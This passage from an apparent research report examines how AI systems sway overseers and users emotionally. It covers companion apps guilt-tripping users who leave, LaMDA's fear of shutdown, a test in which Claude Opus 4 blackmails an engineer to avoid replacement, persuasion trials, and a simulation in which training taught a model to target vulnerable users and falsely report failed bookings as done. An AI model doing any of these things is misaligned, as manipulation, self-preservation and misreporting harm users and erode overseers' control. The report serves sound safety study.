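The experiments may exaggerate the danger in some ways and understate it in others. A professional who has suspended the system a dozen times will be harder to startle than a student who has just met a robot. But the students heard only one scripted sentence, while a current AI system can write to a particular officer about a particular night and answer every reply. Informal role-plays about talking an AI's way out of confinement add little evidence because the players kept their conversations secret. The experiments also measured hesitation in seconds, which would seldom matter on a ward. An uneasy officer would more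 likely put the decision off until morning, an option none of the experiments offered.

### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

The largest body of evidence comes from commercial products, and it concerns users leaving a conversation rather than switching a machine off. Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, and most earn more when people keep talking. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six popular apps replied when a user said goodbye. They had a language model play the user for four exchanges, sent a farewell from a prepared list, and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times with each app.

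Five of the six apps gave emotionally manipulative replies to 374 of 1,000 farewells. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, gave none, so the share for all 1,200 farewells was 31%, not the study's headline figure of 37%. Among those five, the rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. About a third of the manipulative replies only suggested that the user was leaving too soon, which a human friend might also do. Others implied that the chatbot would suffer, or described it as physically holding the user back.

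To test whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes, say goodbye and receive one of six replies. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a later study, 1,137 people read the same manipulative replies, or a blander neutral one, and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Reply to the farewell | Average time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
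|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| "Grabs" the user's arm and forbids leaving | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user and begs | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

The study reports that manipulative replies raised engagement by up to 14 times. The multiple is so large because people who got a neutral goodbye hardly ever wrote again. Even the most effective reply kept people in the chat for only about a minute and a half, roughly six times as long as the neutral goodbye did.

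Of the five tactics, begging for sympathy kept people chatting for the shortest time and was among those that most made them want to quit. Heavy-handed guilt appeals tend to backfire in a similar way. The most effective reply hinted at something the user hadn't heard yet, and people disliked it no more than a neutral goodbye. Participants' reported curiosity helped to explain why that hint worked. Anger explained some of the extra messages after all five tactics, because people wrote back to complain or correct the chatbot. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the increases.

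Many people kept writing out of courtesy. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the user had answered a manipulative reply. Users repeated that they were leaving in about three-quarters of them, and were polite about it in 43%. One participant reassured a chatbot that said it feared being alone, and told it to take care of itself. The hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

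An overseer should worry less about a system that begs than about one that answers a suspension order with "Before you do that, there's something you should know about Ward 4". A hospital's duty officer would be right to want to know, since it might be true and important. If suspending the system is safe for the patients, the officer can suspend it first and then ring Ward 4.

These participants were only ending a chat, and staying longer broke no rule. The audit also can't show why the apps replied as they did. A company might have written such lines deliberately, or training for engagement might have produced them without anyone planning it.

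### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

In 2021 Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI group, began testing whether LaMDA, the company's conversational language model, would use discriminatory or hateful language. Over months of conversation he came to believe that it was sentient, or able to feel. One of LaMDA's replies was that it had a very deep fear of being turned off and that this would be exactly like death.

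In the spring of 2022 Lemoine gave Google executives a document arguing that LaMDA was sentient, a claim they investigated and rejected. He wanted the company to ask for LaMDA's consent before experimenting on it, and he invited a lawyer to represent it. He contacted congressional staff about what he considered Google's unethical conduct. Google put him on leave in June for breaching confidentiality, and he published an edited transcript of the conversations with LaMDA. The company dismissed him in July, saying that his claims were wholly unfounded.

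His belief changed what he did as an overseer, but not Google's decisions about LaMDA. Other people who hadn't had the same conversations had reviewed the same evidence. A company that relied on a single tester's judgement would not have had this check.

Lemoine was plainly sincere, and risked his job for something he thought was being wronged. There is no good evidence that LaMDA was trying to recruit him. The published conversation opened with Lemoine suggesting that LaMDA would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and the model's reply affirmed this. A system trained to continue conversations plausibly would probably give that reply whether or not it felt anything. LaMDA's replies also included a claim that it enjoyed time with friends and family. When Lemoine asked why it described things it couldn't have done, its explanation was that it was trying to empathise. A tester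 can check statements like these, unlike the fear, and they are a good reason to put little weight on the rest of the testimony.

Believing that a machine has feelings affects people even if they have never spoken to it. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which 2,702 participants read descriptions of an AI as autonomous, able to feel, both or neither. Describing the AI as able to feel did more to increase moral concern for AI, while describing it as autonomous did more to make AI seem threatening. Horstmann's group had explained their result mainly by the robot's apparent autonomy, but these findings suggest that its apparent fear may have mattered more, as most of the people who spared it said.

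More concern did not reliably change participants' support for rules about AI. Describing an AI as having feelings affected that support inconsistently, and describing one as autonomous had no effect. An overseer could likewise come to care more about a system without changing their decision about it.

### The campaigns to keep GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and, without warning, removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Some users relied on GPT-4o for writing or advice, and others thought of it as a friend or partner. They protested at once, many under the slogan "keep4o". Within about a day Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said paying subscribers would get GPT-4o back.

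In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. That figure understated demand because only subscribers could still choose the model, and even 0.1% of ChatGPT's users was a great many people. Users campaigned and petitioned again, but this time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement.

The first campaign changed OpenAI's decision within days, a far larger effect than any experiment with robots has produced. But attachment was only one of the reasons. Some subscribers had lost a tool in the middle of their work, and the company stood to lose their fees. OpenAI later said that users had wanted more time to move their work to other models and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

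Users of other products have experienced similar losses. In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) studied posts from five online communities about relationships with AI. In a random sample of 500 posts, a tenth discussed a companion that had changed or disappeared. When the Replika app removed erotic role-play in 2023, users called their companions "lobotomized", and when another app, Soulmate, closed down, users held digital funerals. People who saw their companion as more human tended to grieve more intensely, while those who had ended the relationship themselves showed a greater sense of closure. People who post in such communities are probably more attached to their companions than most users are.

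Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that users tend to think of their AI companion as separate from the software and the company behind it. To someone who thinks this way, an engineer who alters the software, even to make it safer, is harming a third party. Character.AI banned open-ended chat for under-18s after a lawsuit over the suicide of a fourteen-year-old, but some users still described the ban as "absolute hell".

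Applying Noggle's two questions to this distress gives a fairly clear answer. People who have lost something they valued are right to feel sad, and their sadness bears on how a company should retire a model, such as how much notice it gives and whether users can keep their conversations. It has much less bearing on whether the model is safe enough to keep offering.

Sincere concern for a model is harder to separate from manipulation when the model helped to create the attachment. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. A model that flatters people will gain defenders, and OpenAI's managers could then hear sincere appeals from people whose affection the model's behaviour had won by doubtful means. This can happen without anyone planning it, and the affection might have grown without any flattery.

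Some users also posted farewells and pleas that GPT-4o had written when they asked it about its retirement. A manager can treat the user's appeal and the model's differently. The user is describing their own loss and deserves an answer. The model's text is poor evidence that the model feared anything, because a user who had asked for a cheerful goodbye would presumably have got one. Whether AI systems deserve concern for their own sake is a separate question, and the number of people who repeat a model's plea does not help answer it.

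### Models that plead against replacement

Developers have also tested how models respond to the prospect of replacement, and publish the results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks. In May 2025 Anthropic described a test in which its Claude Opus 4 model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. The model read emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Even when the emails said that the new system shared the model's values and was more capable, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs.

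That was coercion, and the testers had deliberately left the model no other way to avoid replacement. When it had other options, such as "emailing pleas to key decisionmakers", the model strongly preferred them, according to the system card. Anthropic considers such pleas an ethical way for a model to argue for its continued existence. They are more honest than blackmail because the decision-makers can see who is asking for what and remain free to refuse.

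Whether such a plea is manipulative depends on its content. If a model pointed out a real fault in its replacement, that would be rational persuasion, and a manager should read it. Inventing a fault, or claiming to be terrified just to get results, would be manipulation. The test used fictional people, so it can't show how real decision-makers would respond.

Anthropic also tried to get Claude Opus 4 to state its goals. The model usually named harmless ones, such as being a helpful assistant, but sometimes it claimed to be conscious or said that it wanted to convince humans that it was. Anthropic found no evidence of coherent hidden goals and noted that the model was nearly always open about what it was doing when it tried to preserve itself. That openness made the pleas and threats easy to spot in 2025, but later models may not be as open. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*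 (2026) describes a test the institute ran in July 2026, during which a model pressured a real software maintainer to approve malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

More recent models seem calmer about their own prospects, at least when asked. The commentary *Fable and Mythos Model Welfare* reports Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5 was "broadly psychologically settled" about its circumstances, and says the model was very sceptical of its own self-reports. According to *Model Welfare*, a summary of an Anthropic system card, several Claude models rated their feelings about 18 topics, and their own retirement scored among the lowest. It adds that Claude considers retirement acceptable if Anthropic archives its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, instead of deleting them.

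Calm answers are no better as evidence than frightened ones, because training could have produced either. The model's scepticism about its own reports seems well founded. An overseer who wouldn't keep a system running because it says it is afraid shouldn't be reassured when it says it doesn't mind being switched off.

The point about archiving is more useful because it doesn't depend on believing the model. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had released publicly for as long as the company exists, so a retired model could, in principle, run again. Most of the pleas described above rely on the switch-off being final. A warning over the intercom in Eindhoven said that the iCat's personality would disappear forever, Nao said it was afraid that it would never be light again, and LaMDA compared being turned off to death. The hospital's bed-planning system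 could plead in the same terms, but if the officer suspends it at five in the morning, the day staff can restart it at nine. If the officer leaves it running and a patient receives a wrong dose before then, the staff may not be able to undo the harm.

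## What experiments show about emotional and moral persuasion by AI

An AI system can influence an overseer without pleading for itself, because it can argue for almost anything. In recent large trials, chatbots argued with paid volunteers about policies, purchases, charities and moral questions. Some trials compared emotional appeals with other methods, and some recorded what people did afterwards as well as what they said they believed.

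### How a persuasion trial works

A trial usually starts by asking volunteers to rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, such as that the police should use live facial recognition in public places. A computer then randomly assigns each volunteer to a chatbot that argues for one side or to a comparison group. Afterwards, everyone rates the same statement again. Some trials also let people act on their opinion at a small cost, for instance by donating part of their pay to a campaign. Because assignment is random, a clear difference between the groups at the end is good evidence that the conversation caused it.

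How large that difference looks depends on what the comparison group did. Akbulut and colleagues gave their comparison group cards with one-sided arguments, so their results measure the effect of a conversation beyond that of reading. In other trials, the comparison group chatted with an AI about something harmless, such as recycling. Those results measure the full effect of the persuasive conversation, so the two kinds of figures can't be compared directly.

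Researchers can also count how often a chatbot uses manipulative tactics, which is much cheaper than recruiting thousands of people. But the count is a good measure of danger only if chatbots that use these tactics more often are also more successful at influencing people.

### How often a model manipulates and how often it succeeds

Akbulut and colleagues measured both with Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model's hidden goal was to win each person over to one side of a policy debate, one of two investment funds or one of two food supplements. In some conversations the researchers also told it to use particular manipulative tactics. In others they named no tactics and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.

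The researchers looked for eight tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false urgency, "othering" (setting the volunteer against some group) and casting doubt on the people and institutions around the volunteer. In the conversations about policy, the model used at least one tactic in 30.3% of its replies when it was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was given only the hidden goal.

The table shows what the volunteers did next. The percentages come from the study's own counts, and the rows about switching include only people who started on the other side.

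| Outcome | Cards only | Hidden goal | Told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: gave up bonus money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: switched funds | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: staked bonus money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: switched supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: gave up bonus money | 10% | 10% | 11% |

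When the model was told to manipulate people, it used these tactics more than three times as often in the policy conversations, but this made no significant difference to any of the policy outcomes. In finance, the instruction did help on one measure that the table leaves out. Among people who already leaned towards the model's fund, 49% moved much further towards it when the model was told to manipulate them, compared with 42% when it had only a hidden goal.

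The orders mattered most for supplements, where 55% of people switched with them and 41% without. Nobody counted the tactics used in those conversations, so the reason is unclear. Volunteers found the health chatbot repetitive and not very knowledgeable. When it had only a hidden goal, it did no better than the cards. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that the model's built-in caution about health may have made it less persuasive.

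Beliefs also changed more than behaviour. When the model had only a hidden goal, the share of people who switched funds was 27 percentage points higher with the model than with the cards, but the share who staked their bonus was only 8 points higher. Indian volunteers were more likely than British and American volunteers to make a commitment on policy or health, but less likely to become firmer in their opinions.

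A company that screens its models by counting guilt trips could therefore approve one that rarely uses them but persuades just as well as one that uses them often. Similarly, a polite, factual conversation may sway an overseer who has learned to spot pressure as much as a pushy conversation would.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, found something similar in a trial with 233 people and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Volunteers imagined facing an everyday problem, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a quarrel with a friend. They rated four options, one sensible and three harmful, before and after a conversation of at least ten turns with a chatbot. One version of the chatbot tried to help, a second secretly promoted one of the harmful options, and a third did the same but had a list of psychological tactics it could use.

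In the emotional dilemmas, people moved to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases with the helpful chatbot, 42.3% with the secretly biased one and 41.5% with the biased one that also had the list. In the purchases, the rate was about 60% with each biased chatbot. With the helpful one it was either 28.3% or 35.8%, as both numbers appear in the article.

Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to sway people, which overstates their result a little. Besides the objective, they gave their second chatbot each volunteer's personality profile and told it to think about the person's vulnerabilities before each reply. It probably came up with its own tactics, so the list of tactics added little.

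The list may even have made the chatbot's hidden motive easier to notice. Among volunteers discussing purchases, 28.9% of those who used the chatbot with the list mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being asked, compared with 13.2% of those who used the other biased version. Most people in both groups still called their chatbot helpful.

### Whether fear and guilt work

GPT-4o could choose freely from the list, and it mostly chose pleasant tactics. It tried to make the volunteer feel good in 29.8% of its replies about purchases and 45.8% of those about emotional dilemmas, but used guilt trips in only 2.4% and 5.1%. The model may have favored pleasant tactics because developers train chatbots to be agreeable, so these rates don't show that guilt would have failed.

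Akbulut and colleagues found more direct evidence in conversations about policy. People were less likely to change their minds, or to do what the model was steering them toward, when it appealed to fear or guilt. They were more likely to change their beliefs when it used othering or cast doubt on their surroundings.

These correlations don't establish that guilt puts people off or that othering wins them over. The researchers randomly assigned people to a version of the model, but the model chose its tactics during the conversation. Suppose a volunteer rejects four arguments for high-speed rail and the model then tries guilt. The volunteer's stubbornness would explain both the guilt appeal and its failure. Similarly, the model might have used othering mainly with people who already distrusted the group in question and needed little persuading. To find out what guilt does, researchers would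 have to randomly assign who gets a guilt appeal.

The counts are also uncertain because another language model produced them. It was about 95% accurate on clear examples but matched human raters only 57% of the time on a set of harder ones. The researchers also tested many pairs of tactic and outcome without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the links may be due to chance.

Still, the finding about guilt fits experiments in which researchers controlled who received which message. Strong guilt appeals in advertisements annoyed people, and companion chatbots that begged users to stay did worse than those that hinted that they had news.

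Results differ when the people are simulated. When a language model played the volunteer, Gemini used the tactics in 64.5% of its replies when instructed to and in 22.3% when given only a hidden goal. Both rates were at least twice those with real people. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark whose users also appear to be simulated, reports a very strong correlation (magnitude about 0.89) between how heavily a model manipulated and how much it affected the user. Rare tactics that involved false information, such as faked authority and fabrication, seemed to have the largest effect per use.

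Real people in the Google study responded less neatly than models playing people. One possible reason is that the models learned from stories and articles in which manipulation works. A developer who tested only on simulated overseers might then worry too much about crude pressure and too little about calm argument.

### Why AI beat champion debaters

The best evidence on what makes AI persuasive comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), in which AI models and several kinds of human persuader chatted by text with members of the British public about ten policy questions. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

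Ordinary people shifted opinions by an average of 4.7 points on the 100-point scale, relative to a chat about something unrelated. Professional canvassers shifted them by 6.9 points, the best performers from an earlier persuasion tournament by 7.2, the debaters by 8.3 and AI by about 12.9. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

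The researchers then let 43 of the debaters study the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could see its instructions and read what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. After eight hours of study, they reached 9.7 points, still about 4 short of the AI and not a statistically clear improvement on their earlier results.

The AI finally lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words in under a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Under these limits, the number of checkable factual claims it made in a conversation also fell, from about 37 to about 12.

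Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. False claims seem to have been about as persuasive as true ones. Volunteers could hardly tell the two apart, as the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether the volunteer thought their partner had lied or made things up.

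The slowed-down AI wrote less, replied later and made fewer claims, so that experiment can't show that the number of claims alone was responsible. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, but they didn't establish why. Each claim might persuade people a little more. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. Or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the claims themselves.

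The last possibility should worry overseers most. Hardly anyone can weigh 37 claims in one short chat, even if all of them are true and relevant. A hospital's duty officer could check three claims by phone, but if a bed-planning system sends four paragraphs of accurate figures about a ward, the officer may skim past a request for access to every patient's record. In Noggle's terms, the officer's beliefs would be true but their attention would be in the wrong place.

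The contest didn't test emotional appeals by AI, because the researchers had told the models to persuade with information. It offers a hint about emotional appeals by people. The human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts in 71% of their conversations. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, but the persuaders chose their own approach, so this too is only a correlation.

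### A pound for Save the Children

Another experiment in the same series was about charitable donations. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. Each volunteer had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity after the conversation. The AI, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had instructions to offer concrete facts about what individual donations achieve.

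Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. Most of this difference came from larger gifts, although the AI also persuaded a few more people to give.

A fact can also appeal to emotion, so this result does not show that facts persuade better than feelings. Telling people what a pound can do for a hungry child appeals to their compassion, and it passes both of Noggle's tests. Volunteers found the AI more empathetic than the canvassers, and rated it higher for arousing emotion and for making them think they might regret not giving. But they rated it higher on everything the researchers asked about, so some of them may have been describing the feeling of having been convinced.

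The experiment also didn't test an AI that told a sad story instead of giving facts, so we don't know whether the facts worked better than a story would have. The canvassers had to type, which probably doesn't suit people who usually raise money by talking.

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the volunteers again. Among those who answered the policy questions, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Volunteers from the charity experiment got another £1 about four and a half months after the first, and neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

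This is fairly reassuring for public opinion, since people have time to cool down before an election. It helps an overseer only if the decision can wait or someone can reverse it.

### Changing a mind and getting a signature

An attacker may not need to change an overseer's opinion. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. The experiments used real petitions on subjects such as child poverty, nuclear war and the treatment of pigs. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate page, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition.

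Conversations with AI raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. The correlation between effects on opinions and on signing was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second, and neither figure differs reliably from zero.

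With only eight or fifteen points to compare, a moderate correlation could easily have gone unnoticed. In the second experiment, the strategies also produced similar numbers of signatures, which left little variation to correlate with anything else. Because the comparison was between strategies, it can't show that the people who changed their minds were different from those who signed. The comparison does show that ranking persuasion methods by their effect on opinions is a poor way to find the best one for getting a signature.

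Some of the AI's persuasion strategies appealed to emotion. In one, the AI was instructed to arouse empathy and outrage by using vivid images, asking people to take another's perspective, and pointing out injustice. In another, it asked people to imagine how they would feel later if they had done nothing. Other strategies were to help people plan exactly when and how to act, lead them from small commitments to larger ones, or give them facts.

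| Strategy | Rise in petition signing |
|---|---|
| A free choice among all the others | 23.7 points |
| Making a concrete plan to act | 21.2 points |
| Building from small commitments to larger ones | 20.6 points |
| Facts about the issue | 16.2 points |

The remaining four strategies, including the emotional appeal, the appeal to future regret and the facts about what one person's action achieves, fell between the last two rows. So emotional appeals by AI can work. They produced at least 16 points more signing than an unrelated chat, and did slightly better than facts about the issue, which had been among the best methods for changing opinions. The differences between strategies are modest, and the choice of strategy seems to have mattered less than whether the conversation took place.

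Which people responded may matter more for oversight. In an exploratory analysis, the AI changed opinions mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, but it raised signing mainly among people who already supported it and hadn't yet acted. A duty officer who cares about patients is already a supporter in this sense, so an attacker only has to persuade the officer that pressing the button that grants access would help patients.

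That is harder to resist than a guilt trip because it may contain nothing false or unpleasant. It can still fail Noggle's test of relevance if the access wouldn't help any patient. People in the petition study didn't have to judge whether the request was relevant to their concern, because signing a petition against child poverty obviously serves a concern about child poverty.

### Moral judgements after five minutes

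An overseer who can't be rushed into an action might still come to see a case differently. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), Teng, Zhong and colleagues asked 53 people recruited at the University of Hong Kong to rate eight acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promoted a relative who was bad at the job, and in another, a judge took on a friend's criminal case. Auditors and compliance officers make similar judgements.

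After each rating, the volunteer talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. For half the acts, the chatbot talked about something neutral, such as whether the volunteer preferred cats or dogs. For the other half, it discussed the act and tried to raise the rating if it had been below 5 or lower it if it had been above.

When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98, and was 6.81 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44, and was 4.67 two weeks later, though only 26 people contributed to that figure. Views on punishment shifted only a little right after the chat, and the overall effect had gone two weeks later.

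The chatbot did this without any obvious emotional pressure. Its instructions were to be respectful and neutral, avoid accusations and ask questions. To get a harsher rating, it asked about foreseeable harm or the duties that come with a role, and to get a milder one, it asked about pressure on the wrongdoer or whether the damage could be put right. These are all fair questions, but the selection each volunteer heard was biased. Massimo Renzo thinks even a careful reasoner can be manipulated this way.

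There is good reason to doubt the word "lasting" in the title. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way even without persuasion when people answer a second time. Teng and colleagues checked for this by looking at acts the chatbot hadn't discussed. Ratings of these acts barely moved over the five minutes, so the immediate effect looks real. But over the next two weeks, the high ratings of undiscussed acts also fell significantly, while the ratings the chatbot had already lowered stayed where they were. This closed at least part of the gap between them, and it is unclear how much of the chatbot's effect was left.

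It is also unclear what the volunteers were responding to. Five minutes of balanced discussion might also make people more moderate, and the study didn't include one for comparison. The researchers also didn't ask whether people had noticed an attempt to influence them. They inferred that people hadn't, because both chatbots got similar ratings for being likeable and convincing, but someone can notice that a partner is steering the conversation and still like them.

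A shift of half a point on a nine-point scale is also small, but it could matter to an evaluator whose report depends on whether a system's conduct was "serious" or "moderate", since a slight change in judgement might lead them to choose the other rating.

### How far the results apply to overseers

An adversary who had read these studies would probably avoid heavy guilt-tripping and write a well-informed appeal to something the overseer already cares about. In the Google study, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with failed persuasion. The AI that raised the most for Save the Children was instructed to explain what the money would do, and in the petition study, people who already cared were the easiest to persuade to act.

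But this conclusion combines studies of different questions. Nobody seems to have directly compared a crude appeal with an informed appeal to conscience on similar people. And although crude pressure may be weak, skilful emotional appeals can be effective. In the petition study, the emotional strategy worked, and the best results came from an AI that could choose how to combine feelings, facts and plans.

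None of the volunteers was a trained overseer with a duty to refuse. No rule barred them from donating to Save the Children, signing a petition about trees would harm no third party, and their decisions were often admirable. An officer asked to grant access against the rules has a reason to refuse that the volunteers didn't have. A 13-point shift in opinion might persuade a wavering officer but not a firm one, and the trials can't show how many officers are wavering.

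*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing volunteers who have a reason to resist persuasion. People in the United States answered two-choice quiz questions, with bonuses for those who got the most right. A chat partner, either a person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to steer them to the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The players knew the advice might not be helpful. Even so, Claude's bad advice lowered their scores, and more of them followed it than followed bad advice from people who could earn a bonus for misleading them.

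So a warning and a personal stake in being right didn't give full protection, even against a model that is now old. But the players weren't allowed to search the web, and the volunteers in the Google study couldn't leave their browser window. An overseer can normally check claims, as an officer can by ringing the ward. If most of AI's advantage comes from claims that people can't check in time, checking even a few might make a large difference, but none of these trials measured that.

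Training may help an experienced officer recognise a false emergency that would fool a student, but it may also make the officer more likely to trust a message full of correct drug names and ward codes. Knowledge of the subject gave only a little protection in the contest with the debaters, where AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more.

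The trials also paid people to stay in the conversation, whereas a busy officer can ignore a long message. This should make methods that rely on sending dozens of claims less effective. But most participants had one short chat with each stranger about a subject that wasn't urgent, while an officer may work with the same system for a year and read its messages at the end of a night shift. Nobody has tested whether trust built over hundreds of honest requests makes a dishonest one more likely to succeed.

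Little is known about how AI's emotional and moral persuasion affects people outside the laboratory. Encouragingly, the software maintainer in the UK AI Security Institute's test did not give in, but we can't tell from one refusal how often others would refuse.

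## How training on human approval can reward emotional appeals

In most of those trials, researchers told a chatbot to persuade people. An AI system can also pick up persuasive habits that nobody asked for, because developers train it partly on how much people like its answers. If emotional appeals make people like an answer more, training will tend to make those appeals more common.

### From a rater's choice to a model's habits

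Preference training means training an AI model to produce answers that people rate highly. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer starts with a model that has learned to continue text by training on a huge collection of writing, and trains it to imitate examples of good answers. The model then writes two or more answers to the same question, and a rater marks the best one. People can't rate millions of answers, so the developer uses their marks to train a second model, called a preference model, which predicts how a rater would judge any answer. The main model then writes many more answers, the preference model scores them, and the training software adjusts the main model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

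OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the last stage similarly, but with scores from several sources. Some scores reflect whether an answer is correct or safe, and others reflect whether users like it. The model's behaviour depends on which scores the company includes and how it weights them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, note that developers now often add training material they generate from a company's written principles, but that human feedback is still central.

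Raters are overseers because each score they give is a small approval, and that score reflects their feelings while reading as well as their opinion of the answer. People who felt compassion for the writer of a bad essay told more well-meant lies about it, and a rater who warms to a friendly answer may be similarly generous.

This can happen without anyone intending it, because training makes high-scoring answers more common whether they scored well for flattery or for good advice.

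### How a small bias decides the winner

Suppose that a rater's mark is the quality of the answer plus some multiple, *b*, of its emotional effect on the rater:

rating = quality + *b* × emotional effect.

A rater with *b* = 0 judges only quality. The table uses invented numbers to compare a plain answer with a worse one that flatters or pleads with the rater.

| Answer | Quality | Emotional effect | Rating if *b* = 0.2 | Rating if *b* = 0.3 |
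|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Flattering or pleading | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

The plain answer wins when *b* is 0.2 and loses when *b* is 0.3. The two answers tie at *b* = 0.25, where the plain answer's 0.2 advantage in quality equals *b* times the other answer's 0.8 advantage in emotional effect. A rater whose *b* is just above 0.25 still cares mostly about quality, and would probably say so if asked.

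A gap of 0.04 in one rating hardly matters, but training repeats the comparison many times. Suppose the model initially flatters in 1% of its answers, and each round of training raises the odds of flattery by half. It would flatter in about 37% of its answers after ten rounds and about 97% after twenty. Real training is less regular, and developers usually limit how far it can move a model from its starting point, but the direction would be the same. If *b* were 0.2, the same process would make flattery disappear.

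Using more raters doesn't solve the problem. If some raters like long answers and others like short ones, their preferences roughly cancel out over thousands of ratings. But when most raters share a weakness, the preference model learns to score answers that appeal to it as if they were better.

The value of *b* probably also depends on the kind of appeal. Chatbots that begged users to stay made many of them want to quit the app, so *b* may be negative for begging, and training would tend to remove it. Praise, agreement and reassurance are more likely to survive training. Developers call the resulting habit sycophancy, which means putting agreement or flattery ahead of accuracy.

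### Models that learned whom to manipulate

Raters differ, and a model that can tell them apart can treat them differently. Suppose 98 raters in 100 have a *b* of 0.2 and the other two have 0.3. The average is 0.202, so a model that couldn't distinguish them would score best by answering everyone plainly, but one that could identify the two would score higher by flattering only them.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, produced this result in a simulation. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training, and had other language models play its users. After each round of conversations, they trained the Llama model towards answers that received a thumbs-up and away from those that received a thumbs-down.

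In one setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot about problems such as a temptation to take drugs. When all the users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour, it began to recommend violence, theft and drug use within a few rounds of training. When only 2% did, it learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving the other 98% sensible advice. The descriptions made the 2% easy to spot by portraying them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held when the researchers left those traits out.

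In another setting, a booking tool failed and users couldn't see the failure. They disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to tell them the booking had gone through or to talk them out of the trip.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language would have missed much of this, because the trained models often scored no worse on them than the original. The version that had learned to target 2% of users showed no difference. Williams and colleagues also had a model write out private reasoning before it answered. The model nearly always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good, so a reviewer might have found the reasoning caring.

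These users were language models following the researchers' instructions, and real people may not reward a chatbot for encouraging drug use. Williams and colleagues argue only that a small minority plausibly give such feedback, and that this is enough to produce the effect. The models are also old and small by today's standards.

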